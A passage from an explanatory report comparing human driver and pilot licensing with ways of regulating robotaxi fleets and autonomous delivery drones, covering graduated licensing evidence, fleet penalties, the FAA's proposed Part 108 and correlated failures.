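Adding suppliers would also do little against an outside event that affects them all. If two companies had shared the 829 cars caught in the San Francisco blackout, with the same confirmation procedure and the same number of remote staff per car, the queues would have been just as long. Cars that could cross dark junctions without asking for help would have kept moving, whichever company ran them.

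A regulator could limit the share of a district's robotaxis that run any one controller. This would reduce the maximum number of cars there that a software flaw could stop. But it would restrict the company with the safest cars and move some of its passengers into less safe ones, so the limit makes sense only where several controllers have similar safety records. Where one controller is clearly safer, a limit on the total number of robotaxis in the busiest streets would reduce the risk of a blockage without favouring the less safe ones.

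## Comparison with licensing human drivers and pilots

Licensed drivers differ in how they drive, and the authorities can test, restrict or suspend each one separately. A robotaxi company's permit covers thousands of cars that all drive alike, so only some parts of a licence have an equivalent for a fleet.

### What a licence does

| Part of a licence | Nearest equivalent for a fleet | What is missing |
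|---|---|---|
| Minimum age and medical standard | Checks of each machine's sensors, motors and brakes | Any measure of maturity |
| Knowledge test | The company's statement that the controller can obey traffic law | Questions from an independent examiner |
| Practical test | Test miles, simulation and test flights | For cars, an examiner who chooses the route |
| Graduated privileges | Permits in phases and a limited operating domain | Learning by the machine itself |
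| Rating for an aircraft type | Approval for a new model of vehicle | Approval for new driving software |
| Recurrent checks | Monitoring, company reports and permit renewals | An official test after each update |
| Penalties and suspension | Notices, fines, recalls and permit suspensions | A way to suspend the controller without stopping the service |

A minimum age is a rough substitute for a test of judgement. Some 14-year-olds would drive carefully, but nobody can reliably identify them, so the law excludes them all. A controller has no comparable age, because the years a company has spent developing it are a poor guide to how it will behave. The medical standard is easier to apply to a controller, since an eye test and a camera calibration serve much the same purpose.

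Arizona requires new human drivers to pass a knowledge test. For automated vehicles, according to Smith and Wansley, it instead requires a written statement from the company that the vehicles can comply with traffic law and can reach a safe state when they meet a situation they cannot handle. A written exam for controllers would probably not help much, though. In 2025, Waymo's cars stopped for school buses but then drove off too early, an error such an exam might not have caught.

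A pilot who moves to a different type of airliner needs a rating for that type. In a robotaxi fleet, the car usually stays the same while over-the-air updates change the software that drives it. California's permit rules do not cover these updates, although an update is more likely than a change of vehicle to put the same fault in every car.

### What a short test reveals

A driving test is too short to measure how safely someone drives. It might cover 10 miles, and by the rule of three, 10 miles without a serious mistake would give 95 per cent confidence only that the driver makes fewer than one every three miles or so.

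The driving test works fairly well for people because examiners already know a great deal about them. Someone who stops for a woman in a red coat will also stop for a man in a blue one. By 17, a candidate has spent years learning how objects move and what children do near a ball. The examiner only has to find out whether the candidate can apply this knowledge while driving.

Suppose 80 of every 100 candidates are ready to drive, and the test passes 95 per cent of the ready candidates and 20 per cent of the others. Then 76 ready candidates and 4 unready ones pass, so 95 per cent of new licence holders are ready. Licensing authorities can estimate such figures because millions of people have taken the test and driven afterwards, but they have no large population of similar controllers to compare a new one with.

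Passing a licensing exam does not ensure safe driving, even for people. *Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers* notes that newly licensed young drivers still have disproportionately many crashes per mile.

A driving examiner can assume that anyone able to pass the test would recognise a person pushing a bicycle, but cannot assume this of a machine. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a wide road. The NTSB found that the car's system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never accurately classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. It attributed the crash mainly to the inattention of the safety driver, who was looking at a phone, and to Uber's poor safety procedures. Its finding about the classification does not establish whether a trained model or conventional code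 was at fault.

*Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots*, a study of naval aircraft, describes a similar gap. An autonomous system completed a pilot's task under controlled conditions, and an examiner who saw only those flights would have passed it. The system then failed in conditions that nobody had anticipated, where a pilot would have used judgement.

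Engineers can test a controller for much longer than an examiner can test a person. They can combine the miles driven by the whole fleet and repeat one simulated scene 10,000 times with small changes, whereas a human candidate would tire and start to remember the answers. The controller is also not impaired by alcohol or fatigue.

This advantage lasts only until the software changes. A person who passes a driving test is much the same driver a few months later, but an operator may replace a controller's software in that time, and each new version needs at least some new evidence.

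### Whether graduated licensing works

Graduated licensing gives new drivers their privileges in stages. A learner drives under supervision, then alone with restrictions, such as a ban on night driving or teenage passengers, and finally with a full licence. New Zealand introduced the first full scheme in 1987, according to *Pathways linking car transport for young adults and the public health*, and the first three-stage programme in the United States followed in 1996.

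The best-known review of the evidence on graduated licensing is *Graduated driver licensing for reducing motor vehicle crashes among young drivers*, by Russell, Vandermeer and Hartling (2022). They conclude that these schemes reduce young drivers' crashes by varying amounts, and that stricter schemes seem to prevent more deaths. In five studies of injury crashes per head of population, the median fall was 21 per cent and the range was 2 to 46 per cent.

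None of this evidence comes from randomised trials. *Effects of interventions for preventing road traffic crashes* reports that all 34 studies in the 2011 edition of the review were observational. Some compared different places and others compared the same place before and after a new law, so changes in cars, traffic or policing may have affected the results. The same overview reports that an earlier review of seven studies found no reduction.

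A comparison group helps to separate the effect of a law from other changes. *Description of Various Factors Contributing to Traffic Accidents in Youth* summarises a study by Kaafarani and colleagues of crashes before and after a 2007 law. Crashes fell by 37 per cent among drivers aged 16 and 17, 25 per cent among those aged 18 to 20, and 15 per cent among those aged 25 to 29. The new restrictions probably did not apply to the oldest group. If crashes in the other two groups would also have fallen by 15 per cent without the law, the law itself cut crashes by about 26 per cent in the youngest group (0.63 / 0.85 = 0.74) and about 12 per cent in the middle one.

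National totals are less informative because they also reflect improvements in car safety. IIHS, a research institute funded by American insurers, reports that teenage crash deaths fell from 5,819 in 1996 to 2,899 in 2024.

The schemes work partly by keeping new drivers away from danger. The National Safety Council's *Teen Drivers* reports that 16- and 17-year-olds make only 1 per cent of their trips between midnight and 6 am but have nearly 15 per cent of their fatal crashes then. A trip in those hours is therefore about 17 times as likely to end in a fatal crash as one at any other time. *Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers* links the safety gains to this kind of restriction and to people getting their licences later.

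Practice also seems to matter. Virginia Tech's *New study* (2025) reports that teenagers who practised with a parent or another licensed driver had fewer crashes once they drove alone. More careful families may practise more, which would exaggerate the effect. Age matters too, because youth and inexperience independently raise the risk.

According to IIHS, past studies conflict on whether the restrictions only postpone crashes until drivers are older, but the most recent work finds no increase in older teenagers' crashes. People can also avoid the stages by waiting until they are older to get a licence. According to GHSA's *Causal Factors Associated with Higher Crash Rates Among Young Drivers* (2025), those who get their first licence at 18 or later have the highest crash rates of all new drivers, and a growing share of new drivers miss out on graduated licensing. GHSA, an association of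 state highway-safety offices, is still investigating why the rates are so high among those first licensed at 18 or later.

### Whether staged permission works for the same reasons

Restricting a fleet's operating domain works much like a night-driving ban, because it prevents failures whether or not the controller ever improves.

Since 2007, Queensland has required learners to complete 100 hours of supervised driving (Senserrick, Boufous and colleagues, 2018, *Associations between graduated driver licensing and road trauma reductions*). At an average of 25 mph, that is 2,500 miles. California requires a robotaxi company to complete 50,000 miles, twenty times as many, before driverless testing. But learners improve as they practice, while a controller with fixed weights is the same at the end of those miles as it was at the start. The miles make it safer only if engineers study the failures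 and change the software, so a company that barely looked at its recordings could meet the requirement and learn almost nothing.

A restriction that ends after a year makes some sense for a 17-year-old driver, who is still growing up. A controller does not mature with age, so a year without new evidence or new software is no reason to lift a restriction on it.

Teenagers also reach a full licence on different days, so a state that relaxes its rules too far will see the extra crashes build up as each group of learners moves on. An operator, by contrast, can give thousands of cars a new privilege in one evening. If a company replaces its driving software after getting its permit, the new software is inexperienced, like the 18-year-old who skipped the stages, and it drives every car in the fleet.

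Evidence from graduated licensing is stronger support for limiting where and when a fleet may drive than for requiring a fixed number of test miles.

### Penalties for one driver and for a fleet

Traffic penalties encourage people to drive more carefully and take some of those who do not off the road. Many places count each driver's violations and suspend the licenses of those with too many. Such a count is difficult to apply to a controller.

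Repeating one kind of violation after the company has said it repaired the fault is a better reason to suspend a controller than exceeding a yearly limit on violations. If a state allowed each driver four violations a year and treated Waymo's controller as one driver, the whole fleet would have to stop after four violations in about 312 million miles, which is far too strict. Allowing four violations for every 13,750 miles, the distance an average driver covers in a year, would be far too lenient, because the fleet could then commit about 90,000 violations a year.

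Until recently, California law did not explicitly give police a way to enforce traffic rules against a company whose car had no safety driver. Smith and Wansley explain that a 2024 statute lets officers issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the company. Under Arizona law, the company may receive an ordinary traffic citation.

A fine may persuade a human driver to slow down, but for a company that runs thousands of cars, the evidence in the citation probably matters more than the fine. Waymo linked 12 school-bus citations to the same software flaw. A court that treated each one as a different driver's mistake would have missed the connection, so someone has to compare citations from different towns and check which software version each car was running.

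Arizona can also suspend the registration of an automated vehicle that is in an unsafe mechanical condition and endangers people. This makes sense for a fault in a single vehicle, such as worn brakes, but if the flaw were in the shared controller, thousands of other vehicles with the same flaw would stay on the road.

California has tried stronger measures. After a Cruise robotaxi and a fire engine collided in 2023, the DMV made Cruise halve its fleet. Halving a fleet roughly halves the number of expected failures, but each remaining car is as dangerous as before. That October, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian, and Cruise told regulators about the first collisions but not the dragging. The DMV then suspended Cruise's permits because it considered the cars unsafe and because Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise also paid a $1.5 million federal fine, and General Motors closed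 the company in December 2024.

A regulator that suspends Waymo has to consider how the company's passengers will travel, a problem that courts don't face when they suspend one person's licence. Waymo dominates the American robotaxi market, so regulators could hesitate to suspend it even when the evidence is strong. Suspending Cruise was an easier decision because Waymo could keep driving in San Francisco.

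California's freeway ban of November 2026, which left Waymo's city service running, suggests that the decision to suspend a fleet is easier when the suspension can be partial. Competition would also help, because a city with several operators could suspend one with less disruption to passengers. Smith and Wansley warn that a few companies may come to control large parts of the transport system, and they want regulators to keep the market open to new ones, mainly to prevent monopoly abuse.

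### Part 108 and the end of the individual pilot certificate

The FAA's current rules for small commercial drones, known as Part 107, require a remote pilot to pass a knowledge test but not a flying test. Under the proposed Part 108, nobody who runs a flight beyond visual line of sight would need an FAA certificate.

In passages quoted by the drone news site DroneXL (2025), the FAA argues that a pilot's certificate no longer suits the work because the industry increasingly relies on technology instead of human intervention to keep flights safe. It calls the alternative a "corporate responsibility model", in which the company must make sure its staff are competent.

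The company would appoint an operations supervisor with final authority over the safety and security of all its drones, and would decide for itself whether the supervisor's training, experience or expertise is sufficient. The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* also describes a flight coordinator, who oversees flights directly and intervenes if necessary. DroneXL points out that a company would need coordinators only if the drone manufacturer's instructions call for them. If the FAA accepted a design that doesn't require one, the drone could fly with nobody watching it.

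Several rules for coordinators would replace parts of a pilot's licence:

- at least five hours of experience with the make and model in the past 12 months
- a duty period of no more than 14 hours a day and 50 hours a week, with ten hours of continuous rest beforehand and one day off a week
- a security check, which may include fingerprints
- no medical certificate, although staff must not work if they know they are unfit

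Morgan writes in *FAA’s Proposed Part 108 Rule* that all staff would need new training at least every 24 months. Nilsson (2025) writes in *The BVLOS Rulemaking* that a company could not assign a coordinator more aircraft than that person can safely manage in both normal conditions and emergencies.

Coordinators could give the drone simple commands to carry out, such as a change of speed, height or heading, but they would have no joystick. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports that industry groups and many operators object to this because it effectively rules out traditional piloting.

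The Transportation Trades Department (2025), which represents 39 unions, argues in *FAA Must Prioritize Safety* that the standards are too low and that remote pilots should have training and certificates equivalent to those of commercial pilots. It compares the five hours with airline and charter rules, which require 25 hours of paid flights with a check pilot. It also wants the FAA to consider something like line checks, in which an examiner observes a pilot during normal work.

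Pilot Institute, a training company, makes a similar comparison in comments reported by DroneXL (2025). In crewed aviation, even the dispatchers who plan flights from the ground need a certificate and 200 hours of approved training. Pilot Institute proposes that coordinators hold the existing remote pilot certificate with an added rating for autonomous flights beyond visual line of sight. The unions, which represent pilots, and Pilot Institute, which sells courses, both have an interest in the outcome.

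More flying practice would do little against many shared faults. At Pendleton in 2024, Amazon's drones shut off their own motors as they came in to land. A drone that falls from 217 feet hits the ground in about four seconds, and commands for speed, height and heading are useless without motors. At Tolleson in 2025, an alert coordinator could have held back the second drone, given an alarm, a clear rule and the authority to stop launches. A useful exam for coordinators would therefore include the unexplained loss of one drone and the loss of contact with 20 at once, since 25 hours of uneventful deliveries would not prepare anyone for either.

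If the FAA no longer checks individuals, it has to check companies well. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* supports moving responsibility to the company, because that is how large drone programmes work. But it warns that routine flights without enough inspectors, maintenance standards or enforcement powers could undermine public confidence.

The final rule could still change these requirements, but a senior transport official said in July 2026 that it would closely resemble the public version (FedScoop, *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*).

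### Licensing the machine or judging the company

The study of naval aircraft proposes to certify the machine for particular tasks that now require a pilot:

1. Engineers break down what a qualified pilot does into basic requirements.
2. They write a specification of the conditions in which the system may act by itself.
3. They analyse the specification with formal methods, which use mathematical proof, and give developers a protocol for keeping the vehicle within those limits.
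4. They work out how far the sensors can deteriorate before the system no longer has enough information for sound decisions.

This method has an advantage over a road test because a proof can cover every case that the specification describes. But the specification cannot describe a situation that nobody has thought of, and the system failed in flight in just such a situation. The navy deals with this problem in people largely through trust. A commanding officer who declares a pilot fully qualified is trusting that pilot's judgement when something goes wrong, and there is no comparable basis for trusting a new controller.

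A licence for a machine would also need a rule for updates. Operators would delay urgent fixes if every new version required a new licence, but a licence that never lapsed would soon cover software that nobody had examined. The limit on sensor deterioration creates another problem for fleets, because one dust storm could push every drone in a city past it at once.

Bryant Walker Smith, a co-author of *Regulating Robotaxis*, would focus on the company. He argues that until an automated vehicle has a long record on the road, nobody can judge its safety well, and the best available indicator is whether its maker is trustworthy. Smith also advises the State of California, so he has some connection to its rules.

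The Uber crash supports the case for assessing the company. Smith and Wansley think regulators might have prevented the crash by asking Uber how it made sure that its safety drivers stayed alert, which an official could have asked without understanding neural networks. Assessing the company also suits correlated failures, because the same company decides on every update, restriction and repair, and its habits usually last longer than a software version.

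A company's trustworthiness is hard to measure. Officials may trust a company because it is famous and its documents are well written, and new managers or financial pressure can change how it behaves. Regulators can reduce this problem by checking how soon the company reports failures, whether its account matches police and camera records, and whether it restricts its service while a repair is uncertain. Waymo's record on restricting service is mixed, since it acted at once after the April 2026 flood incident but refused the Austin school district's request in 2025.

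Regulators who judge a company still need to see tests of its machines, because an honest company can release a dangerous update. The company's good faith is not evidence of how its network will classify, for example, a woman pushing a bicycle.

### How independent human errors are

Human errors are less correlated than fleet failures, but they are not independent, because weather alone can affect many drivers or pilots at once.

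Suppose a city with a million drivers has 100 crashes on an ordinary day and 300 on an icy one, and one day in 50 is icy. The average is 104 crashes a day. If the drivers' errors were independent, the standard deviation would be about 10, but the ice raises it to about 30, even though the correlation between any two drivers' crashes is only about 0.0000075.

Emergency services have to plan for such days, but even on the icy day, 999,700 of the million drivers do not crash. They slow down by different amounts, choose different roads or stay at home. If a controller has a flaw that makes one car in ten stop on ice, a fleet of 4,000 will have 400 stopped cars on the same morning.

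People can also make the same mistake in the same place. When a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus in Austin in January 2026, five human drivers did the same. Five violations at one bus are hard to explain as independent errors. The drivers may all have been in a hurry, or the later ones may have followed the earlier ones.

Many people get tired at the same times of day. Teenagers' fatal crashes are concentrated after midnight, probably because of tiredness, though darkness, alcohol and passengers also contribute and the figures do not separate these factors.

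Shared training may be the closest human equivalent of a shared controller. Pilots worldwide received stall training after the Air France crash of 2009, which suggests that the gap in training was not limited to one crew. Retraining them took far longer than an over-the-air update would. But each pilot also had other experience, so the gap in training did not guarantee that every crew would respond the same way.

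Part 108 could make human errors more correlated, because each company would train its own coordinators. If a company's course left out what to do when several drones lose contact, all its coordinators on duty might hesitate. A national exam would set a minimum standard for all companies, but a gap in the exam could lead to the same gap in every company's training.

A fleet also increases the effect of one person's fatigue. A tired pilot usually endangers one aircraft, while a tired coordinator who supervises 20 drones may miss a warning from any of them. If a whole team starts its 14-hour shift together, everyone will be most tired at the same time. The company can avoid this by staggering the shifts so that some of the people watching the fleet are rested.
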